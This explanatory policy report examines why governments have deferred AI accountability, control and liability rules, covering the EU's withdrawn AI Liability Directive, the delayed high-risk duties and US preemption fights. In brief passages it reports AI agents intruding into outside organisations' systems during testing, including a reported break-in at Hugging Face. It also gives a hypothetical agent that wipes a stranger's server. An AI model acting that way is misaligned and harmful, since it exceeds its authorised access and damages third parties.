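# Why governments have postponed decisions on AI oversight and liability

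## Which decisions are being put off, and what counts as putting them off?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software that works out from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Companies also use them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. AI oversight and liability rules cover what the makers and users of these systems must do before anything goes wrong, and what they owe when something does. Since about 2020, the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and others have debated such rules, adopting some and postponing, dropping or never passing many others.

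Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, because it has no legal personality, so any liability has to fall on a person or a company. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, warned in *AI and the Law* (2025) of "liability gaps", in which no one is liable for what a system did. It added that such a gap is not automatically a flaw, since many ordinary harms carry no right to compensation either.

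Governments have to settle three separate matters. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain and answer for what an AI system does. Control is the legal power to inspect, restrict or stop a system, and the duty to keep it stoppable. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate someone for harm.

A government can settle one of these decisions and leave the others alone. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, addresses accountability by requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the statute imposes no "downstream liability". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act of 2024, addresses control by setting out the powers of the AI Office, a part of the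 European Commission. For the systems it supervises, the Office may demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and order a system off the market. Compensation in the EU falls under different legislation.

Accountability for an AI system is hard to assign because many parties help build and use it. In the Law Commission's example of a hospital diagnostic tool, one company trains the underlying model, another adapts it, a third prepares the medical data, a fourth writes the surrounding software, and the hospital's staff use the result on a patient. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines roles for these parties. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work.

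### Fault, defect and proof

Fault-based liability, most commonly negligence, requires proof that the defendant was careless or acted wrongly. An English claimant has to show that, more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities"), the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. American courts often gauge carelessness with the Learned Hand formula, which the JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, gives as B < P × L. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Under this formula, it would be careless to skip a $2,000 check that would have removed a 1 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss, because the expected loss is $5,000.

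AI makes negligence difficult to prove, particularly the breach of duty. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can work out why. Foreseeability is the smaller obstacle, because a robot moving around a home could obviously hurt a child, and English law does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. Breach is harder to show. If the makers took every reasonable precaution, they were not careless, and the family recovers nothing in negligence.

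Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Its best-known example is product liability, which makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that product liability depends on whether a defective product caused the harm, whereas an ordinary tort case depends on a careless act. A product liability claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

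Product liability law helps a victim of AI only if software counts as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. American courts long held that software was not a product, but some have begun to change course. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and an underage user, a federal district court allowed product claims over design faults such as missing age checks but dismissed those based on the chatbot's words. England is further behind. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that publishes non-binding opinions on English law. The taskforce concludes that strict liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product, which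 excludes most standalone software.

The EU directive also lightens the claimant's burden of proof. A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

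The presumption about safety requirements connects two otherwise separate kinds of law. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) makes the usual distinction that the AI Act aims to prevent harm, while the product directive compensates people after it. Preventive duties, such as testing and record-keeping, bind a company whether or not anyone gets hurt. But a claimant who can show that a company broke a safety duty has an easier case, so a government that postpones the duty may also weaken later claims.

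### What the laws call the systems

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, or built into a regulated product. According to INNOQ's *Article Browser*, an online guide to the Act, providers can exempt a system in a listed area from this label if their own assessment finds that it poses no significant risk.

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind popular chatbots, can perform many different tasks and go into many products. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, and each law or bill sets its own threshold. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive copy of the statute, sets it at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including any later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the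 definition.

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The term includes artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, whose definitions vary considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reports a definition from Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others, under which an AI counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The legal categories are instead based on use, generality or computing power. Even the EU's category of "high-impact capabilities" is defined by comparison with other AI models rather than with people.

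Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, matters because American states have acted where Congress has not. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank, explains that preemption replaces state rules with federal ones, while a moratorium pauses the states' power to regulate and need not set any federal standard. Federal officials can also challenge individual state laws in court, as the Justice Department has done in Colorado alongside the company X.AI.

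### Six ways to defer

A government defers a decision when its officials acknowledge that a question is open but leave it without a binding answer. Governments do this through six main legal or political routes.

1. The legislature passes no law. Congress has enacted no national AI standard, though a presidential order that the Congressional Research Service quotes looks ahead to one ("[u]ntil such a national standard exists").
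2. Lawmakers move an application date, the date from which a duty in an enacted law binds. The European Union moved its duties for hiring tools and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
3. The proposer withdraws the proposal. The European Commission did this in October 2025 with its AI liability directive.
4. A voluntary promise stands in for a duty. Major developers published safety frameworks by choice until California, finding the reporting uneven, made them compulsory in 2025.
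5. Legislators leave the question to the courts. On proving causation in English AI cases, "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases", according to a speaker quoted in the Law Gazette.
6. A higher level of government bars a lower one from acting. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, analyses a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025. The vote was 99–1, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) records, so this example is of an attempt that failed.

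These routes overlap. Judges have to decide the case in front of them even when the legislature hasn't acted, so passing no law usually also leaves the question to the courts.

### Telling deferral from a decision

A government has deferred a decision when officials acknowledge that the question is open and it still has no binding answer. A government that declines to regulate has not necessarily deferred anything, because it may have considered the matter and concluded that having no rule is better than any of the rules on offer.

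The US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is an example of a government deliberately deciding against regulation instead of putting off the decision. Congress reduced federal control of fares and routes and barred states from imposing their own controls. According to the research institute LawAI, it did so because it had determined that "maximum reliance on competitive market forces" would serve consumers. The Act settled the question nationally, whereas the AI moratorium would have blocked state rules without a comparable federal decision. In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress for national AI legislation.

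British product liability is an easy case in the other direction. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the governing 1987 statute "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. According to its *Product liability* page, the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due in late 2027. That report will contain recommendations, which Parliament may or may not adopt.

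Other cases are harder to classify. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, a parliamentary committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" when it urged rejection. Calling it premature implies that the question is still open, which is hard to square with calling it unnecessary. By then the EU had adopted its new product directive, which answers part of the question. But the Commission had identified the wider problem in 2020, and nothing has replaced the help that the withdrawn text offered to people bringing fault-based claims. This looks more like a deferral than a decision, though the case isn't clear-cut.

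The test also gives a split result in English law. The UKJT holds that existing law can largely cope with AI, while the Law Commission holds that the product liability statute cannot. Applying the test to one question at a time resolves this. Existing law settles in principle whether negligence applies to AI, since courts already apply negligence generally, but officials acknowledge that it is still undecided whether makers of standalone software should be strictly liable.

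It is also unclear whether moving an application date counts as putting off a decision. The EU has already decided what its high-risk duties are, but they bind nobody until the postponed date arrives. A lead time that legislators write into a law from the start seems different, because it is part of the original decision. The test also misses questions that officials never mention, however long they do nothing about them, because they have not acknowledged those questions as open.

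### Two invented cases

Suppose an employer in the EU screens applications with an AI tool, and the tool rejects a clearly qualified applicant. The toolmaker is the provider and the employer is the deployer, so it is easy to identify who should answer for the rejection. Equality and data-protection law already give the applicant some rights against them, but the specific duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027. A national authority would normally supervise the tool, but the AI Office would generally do so if companies in the same group had made both the tool and the general-purpose model it runs on.

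The applicant's legal position is weakest on compensation. The product directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost job. The applicant would have to claim discrimination or carelessness, and would then face the problem of showing why the tool rejected them. The withdrawn liability directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a suspect high-risk system and, in some circumstances, presume the causal link.

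Suppose a small firm tells an AI agent to speed up its website, and the agent gets into a stranger's server and wipes the files. The firm, the agent's developer and the maker of the underlying model can each blame the others. If the model is a frontier model, California requires a report when a loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or when a catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. One wiped server would not ordinarily qualify. In the EU, an event that causes "serious harm to property" can count as a serious incident, and the legal definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use, so an authority could in principle have the agent switched off, although the server's owner could not.

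The UKJT expects contracts to settle most questions of AI risk, but they don't help someone who never signed one. If the firm was careless, it is the most likely defendant in negligence. The maker of the underlying model is less exposed to liability where the use was unforeseeable, although A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* highlights the finding that developers who have created a "source of danger" could be liable. If nobody was careless, the result depends on the country and on who was harmed. Under the EU directive, a private person who lost family photographs could claim against the manufacturer of a defective agent. A company could not, because the directive protects only natural persons, and a freelance designer could not claim for files used for work. In England, none of them could bring a strict liability claim over standalone software,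 though the Law Commission has provisionally proposed extending the regime to software and to the destruction of data.

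## Why did the European Union delay its high-risk rules and drop its liability directive?

The EU gave a different reason for each decision. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, dropped its AI Liability Directive in 2025 because it expected no agreement on the text. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities that the duties depend on were not ready.

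### How the liability directive would have worked

The Commission proposed the liability directive on 28 September 2022. In the accompanying memorandum, it argued that fault-based national laws were poorly suited to AI. A victim has to identify who acted wrongly and show how their conduct caused the harm, and the opacity of AI systems can make this impossible or too expensive. The Commission also thought businesses would benefit. In a 2020 survey, 43 per cent of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started named liability as an obstacle.

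The directive would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. It would not have created a new right to compensation, so claimants would still have needed such a claim.

Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to hand over relevant records, even before a lawsuit began, if the company had already refused a request for them. The person asking had to present enough facts to make a claim plausible, and the court had to limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

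Article 4 dealt with causation. Someone harmed by an AI system has to prove that the defendant's fault affected the system's output, and also that the output caused the harm. The directive would have let courts presume the link between fault and output, on three conditions:

1. The defendant had broken a legal duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage. The claimant had to prove this, unless the court presumed it under Article 3.
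2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, led to the damage.

The defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

Suppose these rules had applied to the qualified applicant whom a hiring tool rejected. The applicant asks the toolmaker for its training data records and, when it refuses, gets a court order. The records show that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria. The court then presumes that the bad data affected the rejection unless the toolmaker shows otherwise. The applicant still has to prove that the rejection caused a loss of a kind that national law compensates. The presumption would not apply if the toolmaker had only failed to register the tool with an authority, because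 that failure is unlikely to have changed the tool's output.

The proposed directive's help for claimants had other limits. Claimants suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on breaches of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For AI systems outside the high-risk category, courts could not order disclosure under the directive, and they could presume causation only where they found it excessively difficult to prove. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone notes in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice. An employer whose recruiter followed a low AI score might therefore have fallen outside the directive. Frattone thinks courts could have closed this gap by relying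 on an earlier EU ruling about credit scores.

The proposal also put off a decision on strict liability. In 2020 the Parliament had asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. When the Commission consulted the public, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses called it disproportionate. The Commission decided to ease the burden of proof first and return to strict liability in a later review. Member states would have had two years after the directive entered into force to write it into national law, and the review was due five years after that deadline. The Commission could therefore have waited seven years before reporting on whether strict liability was needed.

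### How and when the Commission withdrew it

Parliament suspended work on the directive until the AI Act was finished, and the Commission sent a version adapted to the Act in July 2024. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee then planned a draft report for June 2025, and the full Parliament was to vote in February 2026.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission included the proposed liability directive among the planned withdrawals in an annex to its work programme, available on the Austrian parliament's website as *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025). It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to make another proposal or take another approach. The Commission used the same words for an unrelated proposal on patents, so it is hard to tell from them what was wrong with the liability directive.

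Sources date the withdrawal differently because it took place in stages. According to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), the Commission announced its intention on 11 February, approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025. In early August, IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported the July decision after Commission spokespeople had confirmed it. European Parliament researchers date the official withdrawal to October.

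The evidence that agreement was out of reach was mixed. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the list, said that proposals sometimes got stuck for many years and that he seriously doubted this one would progress in 2025. The first point does not fit well, because the directive was less than two and a half years old and had spent much of that time waiting for the AI Act, while several other proposals on the list dated from 2012 or earlier. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had also expressed interest in continuing work on it. Šefčovič's doubt about progress in 2025 was more reasonable, because Parliament did not plan to vote until 2026 and its members disagreed about whether the EU needed the directive.

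Šefčovič also said that the Commission could keep a proposal if lawmakers committed to working on it. This seems to have been a real possibility, because a 2008 proposal on equal treatment was on the February list but not among the withdrawals published in October. But support for the liability directive weakened. Kroet (2025) reported on 18 February that Parliament's Internal Market Committee had voted to keep working on the rules, but by May the committee was calling for their rejection.

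### The case for and against withdrawal

Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP) and its lead negotiator on the directive, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). He argued that it would leave liability to 27 different national systems, hurting European start-ups and benefiting only the largest technology companies. In response to the complaint about over-regulation, he pointed out that the AI Act imposes duties in advance, whereas the directive would have applied only after an AI system had caused harm.

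Industry groups replied that the revised Product Liability Directive already dealt with the problem. According to IPWatchdog, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the dropped liability directive would itself have led to fragmented rules across the member states.

Virkkunen and Voss both cited fragmentation to support opposite conclusions. Virkkunen had a point, because each country has to write a directive into its own law, and this one also let countries define "fault" and keep rules more favourable to claimants. But withdrawing it did not make the national laws any more alike. Her argument better supports a regulation, which applies directly in every country. A September 2024 study by Parliament's research service had recommended a regulation on liability for software in general.

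Frattone argues that terms in the proposal such as "excessively difficult" and "plausibility" were vague enough for national courts to read them differently, and that the requirement to show a plausible claim might have overwhelmed the people the disclosure rules were meant to help. Critics also found the proposal's scientific and empirical basis weak. The Commission had estimated that its preferred option would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

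Even so, Frattone concludes that withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. The directive would not have changed the main rules of liability, so companies would have needed advice on each country's law either way. Victims lost the help it would have given them with evidence and causation. Frattone's reading of the proposal seems the better one, and it weakens both Voss's claim about start-ups and the Commission's original claim about business benefits.

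Parliament could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal. In December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee recommended against doing so, by 20 votes to 2 with one abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reports that the centre-right solidly opposed a challenge. Some of the 20 may have voted against a challenge because it would probably have failed, even if they thought the withdrawal was unwise. Frattone had expected the Court to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission had failed to justify it adequately.

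### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The argument that victims don't need a separate AI directive depends on the new product liability rules, which replace rules from 1985 and apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the new rules cover software whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service, and they treat the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

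Several provisions suit AI well. Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but an AI developer generally cannot if the defect came from an update or from machine learning under its control. A developer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. If a defective component makes a product dangerous, the victim can claim the full amount from either the product's maker or the component's maker. Neither can limit its liability to the victim by contract, and national law cannot cap it. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

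The product directive's rules on evidence resemble those in the withdrawn directive. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. Besides the presumptions of defect described earlier, the court presumes causation if a product is defective and the defect typically causes that kind of damage. A claimant who argues that technical complexity makes the case too hard to prove need not explain how the AI system works. These rules cover more than high-risk systems, so for some victims the product directive is more useful than the withdrawn one would have been.

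But companies cannot claim under the product directive, and it does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. The Commission had intended the liability directive to complement it by helping "any type of victim" claim for any type of damage that national law recognised. The table compares the two directives. The right-hand column applies where someone was at fault and national law compensates for the loss.

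| Harm | New Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A defective diagnostic tool injures a patient | Covered | Would have helped with proof |
| A defective AI agent deletes someone's family photographs | Covered | Would have helped with proof |
| The same agent deletes a company's files | Not covered | Would have helped with proof |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant | Not covered | Would have helped with proof |

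Victims described in the last two rows depend on the law of the country where the damage occurred. Some will have a good claim under contract, data-protection or equality law, but they will have to prove it under that country's ordinary rules.

The product directive leaves gaps even where it applies. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may matter a great deal for AI, because developers often cannot predict or explain a system's behaviour, although member states may restrict the defence for particular types of product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Information does not count as a product either. The recital that excludes it mentions media files and e-books but leaves unclear whether a harmful answer from a chatbot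 is a defect in the software or merely information.

A manufacturer is also exempt if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. "Putting into service" means first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company that tests an unreleased AI system outside the EU could therefore argue that the directive does not apply, even if the system causes damage inside the EU.

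AI systems already on sale generally stay under the 1985 rules, so many people harmed by AI in 2027 may still have to use the old law. A system comes under the new rules only after a substantial modification, such as an update that creates a hazard the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee. A system's continued learning can also count as a substantial modification.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

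The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. These duties include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. For listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, 12 months late.

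The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, was more flexible. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the duties for listed uses would have begun after a transition period that started once the necessary standards were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. This gave companies certainty about when to comply, but it meant the duties could not start earlier if the standards were ready sooner.

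A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", into procedures and tests. Following standards is usually voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to have met the legal requirement it covers. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, and regulators in different countries may disagree with the result.

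*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial copy of the regulation's explanatory text, gives the official reasons. According to Recital 40, standards and guidance arrived late and national authorities were set up late, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance so much that keeping the original date was not justified. Recital 2 adds that the systems for assessing products before sale were also late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* similarly says the aim is to give companies the standards before the requirements take effect.

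The Commission's standardisation request of May 2023 gave the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. Their work on the standards was almost 15 months late when the Omnibus came out on 24 July 2026, though neither recital states the length of the delay or explains it. The recitals still called on the Commission to have the supporting material ready "in due time". One likely difficulty is that the Commission issued the request about a year before the AI Act was final, so the drafters had to start work on requirements that could still change.

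The shortage of standards made it harder for companies to comply. It is less persuasive as evidence that outside events forced the EU to delay, because public bodies were responsible for much of the unreadiness. Member states were supposed to set up the national authorities, and the Commission was supposed to provide guidance. The fixed dates also don't ensure that standards will arrive on time. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies could make the same argument for another postponement.

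For some systems the effective delay is longer than 16 months. Recital 39 allows a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin to keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on the market in its original form after the December deadline. AI developers often update their products, which limits the value of this exception, but the exception also gives them a reason to avoid significant changes.

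The postponement also weakens the new Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective if it breaches safety law. The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses will not apply until almost a year after that directive does, so until then a claimant using the presumption will have to rely on a breach of some other safety law. The withdrawn liability directive would have had a similar problem, because its presumption against providers of high-risk systems depended on breaches of the same duties.

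### What the EU did not delay

The Omnibus left the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models in place. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says in the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that companies' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the AI Office's powers to enforce them date only from 2 August 2026 (Jahangir, 2026).

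According to Uuk, about three weeks after receiving these powers, the Commission asked several developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to explain their safety practices and how they were complying with the Act. The Commission is also looking into incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. Stanciuc (2026) calls this an investigation in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. By October, Voss was calling the enforcement inadequate, partly because he thought companies were doing too little to avoid losing control of their models.

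Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, also kept their start date of 2 August 2026, although providers of generative systems already on the market got four more months to add the marks. While postponing other rules, the Omnibus added two prohibitions, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Recital 11 cites an "urgent need" to act against "nudification" apps.

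The EU's record is therefore uneven across accountability, control and liability. It has gone furthest on control of general-purpose models, where a single office now has both rules to enforce and the power to enforce them. But a fine from that office does not compensate the person or business that the company harmed.

### The October 2026 debate

The European Parliament returned to liability on 22 October 2026, in a debate on a global framework for AI. The issue divided the centrist parties that support Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats group, called withdrawing the liability directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, for which people would expect the manufacturer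 to pay. She asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, answered that the EU needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Virkkunen had also said, at a summit in Dublin the week before, that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

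The charger comparison is weaker than it sounds, because from 9 December 2026 the maker of a defective AI product will be liable to an injured consumer in much the same way as the maker of a defective charger. The product directive would not compensate a company whose files an AI agent had deleted, but it would not compensate that company for a faulty charger either.

Kokalari's answer has a different weakness. Frattone notes that the AI Act gives individuals only the right to an explanation and the right to complain to the authorities, not a right to compensation. The Omnibus had also just postponed part of the rulebook that Kokalari relied on. Her argument would be stronger if she could show that national laws already compensate the victims whom the product directive leaves out. That may be true in some countries, but the Commission itself judged in 2022 that those laws were not suited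 to the task.

Van Sparrentak's request to cover testing concerns a problem newer than the 2022 proposal, which came before agents could break into other organisations' computers by themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Reviving the 2022 text would not fully meet van Sparrentak's request, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems. That category is based on how people use a system, so it may not include an unreleased model under test.

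## Why has the US federal government not settled who is responsible for advanced AI?

Congress has not settled who is responsible for advanced AI, largely because its members could not agree whether a federal law should override state AI laws. The White House spent 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, and in 2026 it turned to voluntary agreements with developers. As of early December 2026, no AI-specific federal statute establishes who must test a frontier model or who may stop its release.

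### Attempts to bar state laws first

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. A budget bill suited the moratorium's supporters because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets members strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this rule by tying the moratorium to federal broadband grants, so that a state would have had to comply to get the money.

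Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove it suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise with a Republican colleague fell apart.

President Trump revived the idea of blocking state AI laws in an executive order in December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and to deny some broadband money to states that had them, much as the Senate committee had tried to do. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot cancel a state law by itself, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override state laws.

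According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal government has opposed state rules out of worry that overregulation would slow AI development. That worry could justify replacing heavier state rules with light federal ones, but neither the moratorium nor the order created any federal duties for developers. This history probably made later offers of preemption harder to accept, even those that included real federal duties.

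### How preemption blocked a deal on audits

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months before the announcement, and that its officials' statements and actions shifted remarkably afterward.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them (Roll Call, 2026). The draft would place the largest developers under federal oversight and, in exchange, bar states from regulating AI development for three years.

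Under the oversight half of the trade, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the auditors would have been "independent verification organizations", which would have needed a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department. A developer that broke the rules would have owed $1 million per violation. AI safety groups supported the audits, but NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that they could expose trade secrets.

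The preemption half was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that it would not have applied after a model's deployment or affected generally applicable state laws. State rules on companion chatbots, for example, would have survived. But the preemption half could have cancelled three state laws aimed at frontier developers, which were the closest the country had to binding rules on the most capable models.

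House Democrats rejected the draft bill within hours, even though three Democrats had put their names to it. Bullock, who works at LawAI, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had yet proposed, but concluded that, as written, it would still do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to their announcement on Capitol Releases, the bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident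 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds California uses. The incident must also involve particular kinds of conduct by the model, such as helping someone develop a biological or nuclear weapon.

The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause, but this did not satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI safety rules. The group pointed out that the clause would take effect immediately, while the market for independent auditors would take years to set up. Until then, developers could have been exempt from the state rules without facing a working federal audit. The group also objected that the clause had no end date. The June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, whereas the revised bill would have displaced fewer of them, but permanently.

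Supporters of preemption had a reasonable case, but it is stronger for AI laws in general, which vary more, than for the few that cover frontier models. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed both versions, said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the FRONTIER Act would replace a patchwork of fifty standards with uniform ones. A developer usually releases the same model across the whole country, so conflicting state duties could be expensive. But there was little evidence that frontier laws conflicted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, compared the leading bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would require developers to publish similar safety plans.

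### Congress runs out of time before the election

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bills covered transparency, incident reporting and outside audits for developers of advanced AI, the same duties as in the FRONTIER Act.

In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators had not published a text, but Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, summarises the terms that Senate aides and others had described to Reuters:

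- Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The negotiators also had not decided how much power the government should have to block a release.

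Preemption of state laws was also contentious outside the talks. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

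By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the two parties had not agreed on the bill. A markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would so have to wait for the "lame duck" period between the November election and the new Congress in January. He said this frustrated him, although he had cancelled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety legislation.

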